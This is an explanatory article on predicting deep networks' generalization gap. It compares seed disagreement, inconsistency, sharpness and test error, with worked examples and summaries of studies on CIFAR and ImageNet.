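# Predicting the generalization gap of deep networks: disagreement between seeds, sharpness and test error compared

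## What is the generalization gap, and how does it differ from test error?

A deep network usually does worse on new examples than on the ones it was trained on, and the difference is its generalization gap. Theorists find the gap puzzling because modern networks tend to have far more parameters than training examples. Such a network can memorize its training data even when the labels are random, yet the same network trained on real labels does well on new data. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, traces the puzzle to the 1990s and treats it as still open.

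Researchers have looked for quantities that track the generalization gap. The main candidates are how much separately trained networks differ in their predictions, how sharp the loss is around a trained network, and the error on held-out data, called the test error. Test error is easy to mistake for the gap, but one can rise while the other falls.

### Training, and why it is random

A network that sorts photographs into ten classes is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The top layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

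Error rate and cross-entropy loss are two common ways to score the network's answers. The error rate is the share of examples on which the class the network rates most probable is wrong. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class, averaged over examples. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Unlike the error rate, the loss therefore depends on how confident the network is.

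Training lowers the loss by stochastic gradient descent. The weights start at random values. The algorithm draws a small random batch of training examples, computes which direction of change in the weights would lower the batch's loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. It then repeats this with another batch. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and a run may last hundreds of epochs. The person running the training chooses the hyperparameters, which include the step size (the learning rate), the batch size and the number of layers. A full set of hyperparameters makes up a training procedure.

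The same training procedure can produce different networks from the same training set. In *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, Johnson and Zhang (2023) therefore treat the procedure as a random function that takes a training set and returns a set of weights. The randomness comes from the initial weights, the sampling of batches and any random cropping or flipping of the images. A single number, the seed, fixes all of these draws, so a new seed gives a new network. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that even extremely small perturbations reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge during an early "chaotic" phase, and that this sensitivity fades quickly with further training. Two seeds can therefore produce networks that have the same error rate but misclassify different images.

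Training uses labeled examples. Held-out examples also have labels, but the training algorithm doesn't use these examples. Researchers call them test data when they use them for the final score, and validation data when they use them to monitor or choose between runs. Unlabeled examples are inputs without answers, so researchers can't compute a loss or an error rate on them, but they can still run two networks on them and compare the outputs.

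### The gap in loss and the gap in error

Johnson and Zhang define the generalization gap as test loss minus training loss. Nagarajan and Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, use test error minus training error instead. Under either definition, a network can have a small gap and still perform badly. For example, a network with random weights does equally badly on training and test data, so its gap is essentially zero.

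An invented example makes the relation to test error plain. Suppose that someone trains the same network for four different lengths of time and gets these results:

| Training length | Training error | Test error | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 45% | 50% | 5 points |
| Medium | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Long | 2% | 33% | 31 points |
| Very long | 0% | 34% | 34 points |

The gap grows at every step, while the test error mostly falls. From the short run to the long one, training error drops by 43 points and test error by only 17, so the gap widens by 26. The smaller gap is not a good reason to prefer the short run, since its test error is higher.

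By definition, test error equals the gap plus training error. If all the networks being compared have the same training error, test error ranks them exactly as the gap does. If their training errors are all close to zero, test error is nearly equal to the gap. Otherwise, test error is not a safe substitute for the gap, because a difference in training error can hide a difference in the gap or reverse its apparent direction.

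Training error can be near zero or large, depending on the dataset. In one set of runs by Johnson and Zhang, which varied only the learning rate and training length, the average training error was 0.4% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so the test error is the gap for most purposes. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the average was 24.9%, and individual networks ranged from 3.0% to 56.6%, so a claim about test error there does not carry over to the gap.

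Jiang and colleagues stopped each run when its training loss reached 0.01, rather than after a fixed number of epochs, because otherwise the training loss alone would have predicted the generalization gap. The stopping was slightly imprecise, and the small remaining differences in training loss still correlated weakly with the gap.

### Test loss can rise while test error stays flat

The two versions of the gap, in error and in loss, can also diverge. For example, a network might get 90 of 100 test examples right. Early in training, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on those 90 examples and 0.2 on the other ten, for an average test loss of 0.26. After more training, it is more confident on all 100 examples, and the correct class gets 0.99 on the 90 and 0.01 on the ten. The loss on each right answer has fallen almost to zero, but the loss on each wrong answer has risen from 1.6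 to 4.6. The average test loss is now 0.47, while the test error is still 10%.

*Overfitting Mechanism and Avoidance in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) split the validation set into examples the network classified correctly and examples it got wrong. The whole increase in validation loss came from the misclassified examples. Loss on the correctly classified examples fell, and validation accuracy stayed almost constant.

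Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found an even sharper split between loss and error when they trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epoch 50 and the end, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Over the same period, training loss fell from 0.1 to almost zero and training error from 4% to zero. The gap in loss therefore nearly tripled, from 0.42 to 1.18, while the gap in error grew only from 8.4 to 8.9 percentage points.

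Soudry and colleagues also prove an explanation for a simpler case, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on two classes that a straight boundary can separate. Once the classifier gets every training example right, it can lower the loss further only by making the scores larger, so the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Meanwhile, the direction of the weights settles toward the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which can improve the error rate on new data. But some new examples will still fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and the loss on each of them grows in proportion to the weights. Test loss therefore rises logarithmically even when the error rate improves. The proof does not cover a whole deep network, though the CIFAR-10 run fits the pattern. Soudry and colleagues conclude that validation error, not validation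 loss, should be used to decide when to stop training.

Something similar happens when language models train on the same text many times. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion weights for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). After a while its validation loss rose, but its results on multiple-choice tests kept improving. These tests depend only on which option gets the lowest loss, and although the losses on right and wrong options both rose, the difference between them kept growing. Ni and colleagues suggest overconfidence on certain stretches of text as a plausible cause but do not test this separately. Their comparison is also less direct than the one on CIFAR-10, because they measured loss on ordinary web text and accuracy on exam-style questions.

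### Why predict what labels would reveal?

Anyone with labeled held-out data can measure the gap precisely. The standard error of the measured error rate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and with 10,000 examples it is about half a percentage point. This raises the question of why anyone would predict the gap instead of measuring it.

One reason to predict the generalization gap rather than measure it is that labeled data is expensive. Labeling takes human time, and Nagarajan points out that anyone who collects more labels would rather train on them than set them aside. Unlabeled data is much cheaper, and a predictor that needs only unlabeled data can use examples that often have no obvious use in training.

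A test set also becomes less reliable when people reuse it to choose among networks. If a thousand classifiers answered 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, each could expect 50 right answers, but the luckiest would probably get about 66. Reporting that score would overstate the classifier's true accuracy, which is still 50%. The same thing happens when people choose among many real networks by their scores on one fixed test set, though the effect is much smaller when the set is large.

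The remaining reason is scientific. Nagarajan observes that a network's success on held-out data doesn't explain why it does well on new data. A quantity that rises and falls with the gap across many kinds of training might point to what makes networks generalize, and an algorithm could then aim for it directly. Explaining generalization is a more ambitious goal than forecasting it, and a predictor can be useful for either goal without helping with the other.

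### How to judge a predictor

Researchers usually judge a predictor by how well it ranks many networks, with higher values for those with larger gaps. Its values don't have to equal the gap, and sharpness, for instance, has different units. The standard score for the ranking is Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of networks that the predictor orders the same way as the gap, minus the number it orders the opposite way, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for perfect agreement, -1 for a complete reversal and around 0 for a predictor unrelated to the gap.

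The four invented networks from the table have gaps of 5, 15, 31 and 34 points. If a predictor gives them the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, it orders five of the six pairs correctly. It gets only the long run and the very long run in the wrong order, so tau is (5 - 1) / 6, or 0.67. Test error, with values of 50, 35, 33 and 34, orders only that pair correctly, so its tau is (1 - 5) / 6, or -0.67.

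Readers therefore need to know the target to interpret a tau. In one of Johnson and Zhang's ImageNet comparisons, inconsistency between seeds (how much their predicted probabilities differ) had a tau of 0.92 with the gap in loss but -0.20 with test error.

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven hyperparameters with three settings each. To see what score a very good predictor could reach, they tested one that was the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. It scored only 0.714, because many of the networks had gaps too close together to tell apart.

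A measure can have a high Kendall's tau without being directly related to generalization. Suppose that deeper networks in some collection have smaller gaps, and that a certain measure also happens to shrink with depth. The measure will rank the networks quite well even if depth is its only connection with generalization. Tau doesn't distinguish this case because it pools all the networks regardless of their hyperparameters. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) also discusses this weakness. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a made-up measure based on a network's depth and otherwise random would have scored 0.362 on their networks.

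Their remedy is to compute tau within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, average over all such groups, and then average over the seven hyperparameters. The depth reader falls to 0.11 on this controlled score because it helps on only one of the seven hyperparameters. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes a public contest on predicting generalization that adopted the same idea a year later. Jiang and colleagues call the score only a small step toward establishing causes, and one of their results suggests why. The path norm, which adds up the strength of the connections along every route through a network, had a positive score on all seven hyperparameters, but much of its average came from depth, where it scored 0.934. It scored 0.153 for the choice of optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and 0.049 for the learning rate.

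Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a 50-layer image network on pictures of clothing while corrupting a growing share of the labels. Changing the learning rate tenfold reversed the trend of the path norm. In a related experiment that varied the amount of training data, changing only the optimizer or the learning rate barely affected test error but shifted the path norm by orders of magnitude and altered the shape of its curve. They want researchers to check every new measure for this kind of fragility before interpreting its correlations as causal.

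## How is disagreement between seeds measured?

The simplest way to compare two networks is to run both on the same unlabeled inputs and count how often they predict different classes. This count can reveal differences between networks even when their accuracy is the same.

### Three measures

Let A and B be two networks from the same training procedure, trained on the same data with different seeds. Their disagreement is the share of inputs to which they assign different classes:

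Disagreement = average over inputs x of [1 if class(A, x) ≠ class(B, x), otherwise 0]

To get a figure for the whole training procedure, researchers average the disagreement over many pairs of seeds. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) note in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the definition alone guarantees little. If both networks have a test error of 5%, their disagreement can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It is zero if they give the same wrong answers to the same inputs, and 10% if their errors never overlap. In practice, disagreement is often close to the test error, but this requires further conditions.

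Disagreement ignores confidence. A pair of networks that narrowly prefer different classes counts the same as a pair that are each certain of a different answer. The inconsistency of Johnson and Zhang compares the full lists of predicted probabilities instead, using the KL divergence. For two such lists p and q, this is

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over classes of p × ln(p / q)

The KL divergence is zero when the lists are identical, and it has no upper limit, because it grows as q gives less and less probability to a class that p considers likely. Writing f(A, x) for the probabilities that network A gives on input x, the definition is

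Inconsistency = average of KL(f(A, x) ‖ f(B, x)) over inputs, pairs of seeds and training sets

The two networks in each pair share a training set, so inconsistency captures only the randomness of the seed. Instability captures the luck of the training sample. For a training set S, let m(S, x) be the average of the predicted probabilities over all seeds. Then

Instability = average of KL(m(S, x) ‖ m(S′, x)) over inputs and pairs of training sets S and S′

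If one averages over seeds first, their effect is removed and only the change from redrawing the data remains. Disagreement can reflect either the seeds or the data, depending on which networks one compares. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues measured it both for networks that shared their training data and for networks trained on separate halves of it.

### How disagreement can fall while inconsistency rises

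An invented example with three classes shows how much the measures can differ. Early in training, two seeds choose different classes on 40% of inputs, but only by a tiny margin. Late in training, they choose different classes on only 25% of inputs, but each network assigns almost all of the probability to its choice on those inputs. At both stages, their predictions are identical on all other inputs.

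| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| First seed, where the classes differ | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Second seed, where the classes differ | 0.36, 0.39, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 |
| KL divergence on those inputs | 0.004 | 4.45 |
| Disagreement | 40% | 25% |
| Inconsistency | 0.002 | 1.1 |

The early divergence is 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.36) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.39), or about 0.004, since the third class contributes nothing. Multiplying by the 40% of inputs on which the seeds differ gives an inconsistency of about 0.002. The late divergence is 4.45, about a thousand times larger, and the seeds now differ on a quarter of inputs, so the inconsistency is about 1.1. Disagreement has dropped by more than a third while inconsistency has risen more than 600-fold.

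Real networks can follow a similar pattern. As Johnson and Zhang trained a 50-layer network longer on a tenth of ImageNet, inconsistency mostly rose, as the generalization gap did. Disagreement fell, as test error did, and rose only at the end. They expect the two measures to differ most on complex data such as ImageNet, where networks are harder to train to high confidence.

Johnson and Zhang also define a variant of inconsistency that replaces the KL divergence with the squared 1-norm, then averages as before. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. In the example, the early difference is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and the late one is 0.97 + 0.97 = 1.94. After squaring and averaging, 1-norm inconsistency rises from about 0.003 to 0.94. Unlike the KL version, it has an upper limit, since the squared sum can't exceed 4.

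The 1-norm also has an exact link to disagreement when each prediction is rounded so that the top class gets probability 1 and the rest get 0. Half the 1-norm is then 1 where the classes differ and 0 where they match, so its average is the disagreement. When networks are nearly certain about every input, 1-norm inconsistency is therefore close to four times the disagreement, and the two should rank training procedures similarly. In Johnson and Zhang's limited tests, the 1-norm version tracked the generalization gap about as well as the KL version or slightly better.

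### Estimating them from trained networks

None of these averages can be computed exactly, because they run over all possible inputs, seeds and training sets. Johnson and Zhang estimated them for each training procedure as follows:

1. Draw K training sets that have no examples in common.
2. Train J networks on each set, each with its own seed.
3. Run all the networks on held-out unlabeled inputs, separate from both the training and the test data, and store the predicted probabilities.
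4. For inconsistency, average the KL divergence over all pairs of networks that share a training set, and then over the K sets. Disagreement uses the same pairs.
5. For instability, average the J predictions for each training set, and then average the KL divergence over pairs of sets.

The KL divergence depends on which list comes first, so a full average takes each pair in both orders.

Training the networks takes nearly all the computation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), Johnson and Zhang used four training sets and eight seeds, which makes 32 networks for a single training procedure. Inconsistency is measured over 28 pairs of networks per training set, but instability over only six pairs of training sets. On ImageNet they used four sets and four seeds, or 16 networks. Researchers studying predictors have to repeat this training for every learning rate,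 training length and other setting they compare.

Instability also takes more data to estimate. It compares averaged predictions between training sets, so it needs at least two, and splitting a dataset into separate parts makes each part small. Johnson and Zhang's training sets each held 4,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images or about a tenth of ImageNet. Inconsistency is formally an average over training sets too, but one set is enough to estimate it, so all the labeled data can go into training. This requires at least two networks, which doubles the usual training computation. Leaving out instability seems to lose little. On ImageNet, among procedures whose last training steps added little noise, adding instability to inconsistency raised Kendall's tau with the gap only from 0.92 to 0.94.

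Someone choosing among finished networks needs a value for each network rather than for each procedure. The inconsistency of a single network is the average KL divergence to it from its siblings, meaning the other networks trained by the same procedure on the same data:

Inconsistency of network B = average of KL(f(A, x) ‖ f(B, x)) over inputs and siblings A

To measure disagreement, Johnson and Zhang trained four networks per procedure and averaged each network's disagreement with the other three. Some of their procedures trained two networks together and penalized differences between them. They excluded comparisons within these pairs because the two networks were not independent. Disagreement can also be defined in the same form for a single network.

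Researchers can study the effect of the training sample with less data by resampling one dataset. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) drew examples with replacement until each new set was as large as the original. Two such sets share about 40% of the original examples, so they differ less than two entirely separate datasets would. Across nine chemistry datasets, two networks trained on different resamples differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test examples.

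Prastalo and Jablonka compared individual networks, not averages over seeds, so their figure can include seed effects as well as sample effects. One of their checks suggests that the sample mattered more. Averaging five networks trained on the same resample with different seeds did not consistently reduce the disagreement, though it should have reduced it sharply if seeds were the main cause. Averaging networks trained on five different resamples reduced it by 40% to 54%. These datasets had at most 4,658 training examples, and the relative size of the two effects could be different for large image collections.

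### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Some seeds may also produce better networks than others, which would explain part of the disagreement. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested this with 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths, including zero epochs (no training). Only the seed changed between runs of the same length.

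| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Best run minus worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
| 16 | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
| 64 | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

At 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best seeds passed 95%, which would mean a tenth fewer errors. To test whether this gain would carry over to new images, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points, so picking the best of many seeds would have gained almost nothing on new images. After short training, however, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

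A simple model accounts for the long runs. Suppose that each test image has its own fixed chance of being misclassified, and that every new network flips a separate biased coin for each image. If image i is misclassified with chance e(i) and there are n images, the variance of the test error is

(1/n²) × sum over images of e(i) × (1 − e(i))

For 64 epochs, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Results on individual images also look independent of each other. For instance, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

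If the errors are independent, most of the variation is noise from the finite test set. Chance differences on individual images don't fully cancel over 10,000 images, but they would over an unlimited supply. Jordan proves that the difference between the observed variance and the variance expected from independent errors, multiplied by n/(n − 1) for n test images, is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the networks' true accuracy. The estimated standard deviation was 0.033 percentage points after 64 epochs and 0.52 points after four. A check with 1,000 networks on ImageNet gave 0.034 points.

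The size of the noise is also partly predictable. For problems with two classes, Jordan proves that the variance is about the test error divided by twice the number of test images, provided that the seeds' votes are calibrated, meaning that, for example, among images that 30% of networks put in a class, 30% belong to it. With a test error of 5% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. Across 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, the formula fitted the measured spread almost perfectly.

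In some settings, networks trained with different seeds do differ in true accuracy. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan's estimate of the variance in true accuracy rose fivefold. Networks that were nearly equal on ordinary ImageNet photographs differed more on sketches of the same objects, where the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.257 points.

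Newer measurements on image classifiers mostly show a similar spread. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, ran 50 seeds for each combination of three networks and three datasets. The standard deviation of test accuracy ranged from 0.13 points, for a modern convolutional network (ConvNeXt-Tiny) on CIFAR-10, to 0.69 points, for the same network on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. By Jordan's formula, independent errors on 10,000 test images can't produce a standard deviation above 0.5 points, so those Tiny-ImageNet runs probably did differ in quality.

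In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) compared networks' predictions on individual medical images. They trained a group of 50 networks for each pairing of dataset and architecture, varying only the random initial weights of the last layer. In their main comparison, all but two networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the share of images that received conflicting diagnoses ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood-cell classifiers to 50% for one group trained on breast ultrasound. The evidence that the networks were equally good is weaker for ultrasound, because the test found no significant difference in another ultrasound group whose accuracies differed by up to 16 points.

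These percentages count every image on which the 50 networks do not all agree, so they are not disagreement rates between pairs. If one network differs from the other 49, the image counts as conflicting, but only 4% of the pairs disagree on it. Adding networks can raise the share of conflicting images but never lower it, while the average over pairs does not tend to grow.

### Which random draws matter

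Jordan also varied each source of randomness controlled by the seed separately. In 64-epoch runs, changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when all the sources varied. In four-epoch runs, the corresponding standard deviations were 0.38 and 0.45 points.

In a long training run, slightly changing one initial weight produces almost as much disagreement as changing the seed. Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training and left everything else the same. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Kwok and colleagues also found this early sensitivity. It means that the disagreement comes mostly from training amplifying small differences, whatever their origin.

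Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, found less uniform effects in groups of 100 networks trained on images and on tables of data. Changing the initial weights often produced more conflicting predictions than changing the data order or dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). They counted conflicts only among networks with near-best accuracy, so their results don't directly contradict Jordan's. Still, the results are a reason to change all the random draws together when estimating inconsistency, since changing only the data order could make a training procedure look more consistent than it is.

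## When does disagreement between two seeds equal the test error?

The disagreement between two networks can lie anywhere from zero to twice their test error, but in many experiments on small images it is close to the test error. When it is, the test error can be estimated from two trained networks and a set of unlabeled inputs. If the networks also make almost no errors on their training data, the disagreement also estimates the generalization gap in error. In the worst failures so far, however, the disagreement was far below the test error, which makes networks look more accurate than they are.

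### Networks trained on separate data

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, split a training set into two non-overlapping parts and trained one classifier on each, otherwise identically. On test inputs, the two classifiers agreed with each other about as often as either agreed with the labels. This held for an 18-layer image network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 across different amounts of training data. It also roughly held for kernel methods, which compare new inputs with training examples, and for decision trees on 92 small classification tasks. All the classifiers fit their training data without error, and the pattern held even for those that did badly on test data.

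To see why this is surprising, suppose two networks each get half the answers right on a problem with ten classes. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would agree on 28% of inputs. If they made identical mistakes, they would agree on all of them. Nakkiran and Bansal's result implies agreement near 50%, which neither assumption predicts.

Some bookkeeping shows what has to balance. Let S be the share of inputs on which both networks give the same wrong answer, and M the share on which the first network is right and the second is wrong. The networks agree when both are right or when both give the same wrong answer. The first network is correct when both are right or when only the first is right. Subtracting one from the other gives

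Test error of the first network − disagreement = S − M

Disagreement therefore equals test error only if shared mistakes are exactly as common as inputs that the first network gets right and the second gets wrong. With two classes and equally accurate networks, this means each network shares half its mistakes with the other.

Disagreement can equal test error on average even when the two differ on individual inputs. In the networks Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained, many inputs had more disagreement than error and many others had less, and the differences roughly canceled in the average. This contradicts a simpler explanation, in which all networks get easy inputs right and guess at random on hard ones. With ten classes, a random guess has a 10% chance of matching the label and a 10% chance of matching another random guess, so disagreement would equal error on every input. Nakkiran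 and Bansal tested this explanation by retraining classifiers many times. They rejected it because the error rates on individual inputs did not fall into an easy group and a hard group, and agreement and accuracy often differed on the same input.

Nakkiran and Bansal see the pattern as part of a broader tendency of classifiers that fit their training data perfectly to reproduce the statistics of the training labels, including the mistakes. In one experiment, they labeled CIFAR-10 pictures only as animals or objects and deliberately labeled 30% of the cats as objects. The trained network then called roughly 30% of the test cats objects, although no label identified which animals were cats. If a network's answers on new inputs resemble the labels in this statistical sense, then network A should disagree with network B about as often as it disagrees with the labels. They could prove this only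 for a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example, under extra assumptions. They did not establish the mechanism for neural networks.

### Networks trained on the same data

Training two networks on separate data leaves each with only half the labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether disagreement still matches test error when both networks train on all the same examples and only the seed differs. One would expect the shared data to make the networks agree much more.

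For their main experiments, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They tried two settings each for the width, learning rate, batch size, penalty on large weights and data augmentation (random changes to the training images). They stopped training when the network classified every training image correctly. For each combination of settings, they trained a pair of networks and compared the pair's disagreement with the first network's test error.

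The test error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement when the two networks in a pair were trained on different data, and 1 to 1.3 times when they shared the data and differed only in their initial weights or data order. Sharing the data makes networks agree more, but the effect is small compared with the possible range.

For more precise averages, they trained 100 networks in each of four conditions, using 10,000 training images.

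| What differs between the networks | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

With shared data, disagreement was about 3 percentage points below the test error on CIFAR-10 and about 9 points below it on CIFAR-100. Using it as an estimate would have understated the error by about a tenth on CIFAR-10 and an eighth on CIFAR-100.

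Disagreement also ranked the training procedures fairly well by test error. On CIFAR-10, Kendall's tau between disagreement and test error was 0.86 when only the initial weights differed and 0.81 when only the data order did. Part of this correlation came from the contrast between procedures with and without data augmentation. Among only the procedures with augmentation, the two values fell to 0.65 and 0.63.

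The disagreement between a single pair of networks gives a usable but noisy estimate of test error. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs, the relative difference between one pair's disagreement and the test error averaged 11%. Averaging over four pairs cut this to about 3%. Disagreement also matched test error less closely for simple fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but the two matched again when the training set was reduced to 2,000 digits.

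Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, measured the ratio of disagreement to test error over a wider range of settings. They trained groups of five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many widths and batch sizes. The ratio was high for networks that could barely fit all the training data, and it dropped quickly once fitting became easier. Every group with a ratio below 1 had zero training error, while groups that still made training errors tended to have ratios above 1. This agrees with Johnson and Zhang's caveat that the evidence for the equality comes from networks trained to zero training error. Even among those networks, the ratio varies with ordinary choices such as width, so whether it equals 1 depends partly on the settings tested.

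*How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) also says the exact relation between disagreement and accuracy is unclear in advance. It instead conjectures that polarization, a quantity that links the error of a majority vote to the networks' average error and their disagreement, is 4/3 for most networks with zero training error.

### Why calibrated votes make the two equal

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues explain the match through calibration across seeds. Each network predicts the class it rates most probable, and the share of seeds that predict a class must match how often that class is correct, as in Jordan's proof. For example, of the images for which 80% of seeds predict "cat", 80% must be cats. This condition applies to the whole population of seeds. Single networks tend to be overconfident, but earlier research had found that groups of them are often well calibrated.

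The proof is short for two classes. Take all the inputs for which a share q of seeds vote for class 0. Two random seeds disagree on such an input if the first votes for class 0 and the second for class 1, or the other way round, so

Disagreement = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

If the votes are calibrated, a share q of these inputs belong to class 0, and a share 1 − q of the seeds get them wrong. The remaining share 1 − q of the inputs belong to class 1, and a share q of the seeds get those wrong. Therefore

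Test error = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

With q = 0.8, a group of 100 such images looks like this:

| True class | Images | Average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 80 | 20% | 32% |
| Class 1 | 20 | 80% | 32% |
| Both | 100 | 32% | 32% |

The disagreement rate and the error rate differ for each class and match only in the combined group. This fits the finding that in real networks the two aren't equal input by input. Since the match in the combined group holds for every value of q, it also holds for the whole test set. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues extend the proof to any number of classes and weaken the condition, so that calibration only has to hold after pooling all the classes. The proof does not depend on the type of classifier or on where the randomness comes from.

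The same reasoning explains Jordan's formula for how much test accuracy varies between seeds. If a share e(i) of networks misclassify image i in a two-class problem, two networks disagree on it with probability 2e(i)(1 − e(i)). If errors are independent, as Jordan assumes, the variance of test accuracy is therefore the disagreement divided by twice the number of test images. Under calibration, the disagreement equals the test error, so the variance is the test error divided by twice the number of test images.

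If the votes are not calibrated, disagreement underestimates the test error when they are overconfident and overestimates it when they are underconfident. Suppose that 80% of seeds still vote for class 0 but only 70 of the 100 images belong to it, so the votes are overconfident. The disagreement remains 32%, because it doesn't depend on the labels, but the test error rises to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 38%. If 90 images belong to class 0, the votes are underconfident and the test error is only 26%.

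A second theorem limits the damage. For each vote share q, take the difference between q and the actual frequency of the classes that received that share. Weight it by how often that share occurs, and add up over all values of q. This sum is the calibration error, and Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

|Disagreement − test error| ≤ calibration error

where the disagreement and the test error are averages over seeds. In the example with 70 images, class 0 has a vote share of 0.8 and a frequency of 0.7, while class 1 has a vote share of 0.2 and a frequency of 0.3. The calibration error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, but the real difference is only 0.06.

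The limit was similarly loose in their experiments. For CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their initial weights, they estimated a calibration error of 0.098, about three times the actual difference of 0.030 between disagreement and test error. For the corresponding CIFAR-100 networks, the calibration error was 0.38 and the difference was 0.087. On CIFAR-10, however, the equality was less exact for networks that shared their training data than for networks that did not, and the calibration error was also higher, by a factor of about two.

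Calibration is enough to make disagreement equal test error, but the two can also be equal without it. In a two-class example by Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 10% of seeds vote for class 0 on half of the inputs, and 20% do so on the other half. The disagreement is 18% on the first half and 32% on the second, for an average of 25%. Class 0 is correct for 25% of the first half and none of the second, so the test error is 30% on the first half and 20% on the second, which also averages 25%. Yet the votes are badly calibrated on both halves. Finding that disagreement equals test error on one dataset therefore doesn't prove that the votes are calibrated.

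The theorems also don't explain why the disagreement between a single pair of networks is usually so close to the test error. Calibration is a property of votes from many seeds, and two votes give only a very crude estimate of a probability. For the CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in initial weights, the calibration error was 0.45 with two networks and 0.098 with 100. A single pair still gives a good estimate of the test error because disagreement varies little between pairs.

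### Mistakes that all seeds share

Disagreement can't detect a mistake that every seed makes. Suppose the seeds' votes are calibrated on 90% of inputs, but on the other 10% all seeds choose the same wrong class. That 10% adds 10 percentage points to the test error and nothing to the disagreement. If the rest of the data adds 5 points to both, the disagreement is 5% and the test error is 15%. Training more seeds doesn't help, because they would all repeat the mistake.

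The calibration theorem still holds here. On the affected inputs, a class with all the votes is always wrong, and a class with none is always right. Each of these adds 0.1 to the calibration error, for a total of 0.2, which is more than the actual difference of 0.1 between disagreement and test error. But calculating the calibration error requires labels, because without them unanimous wrong votes look the same as unanimous right ones.

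In the earlier breakdown, M can't be negative, so S, the rate of these shared mistakes, must be at least the test error minus the disagreement. For the CIFAR-100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, a typical pair therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 8.7% of the test images.

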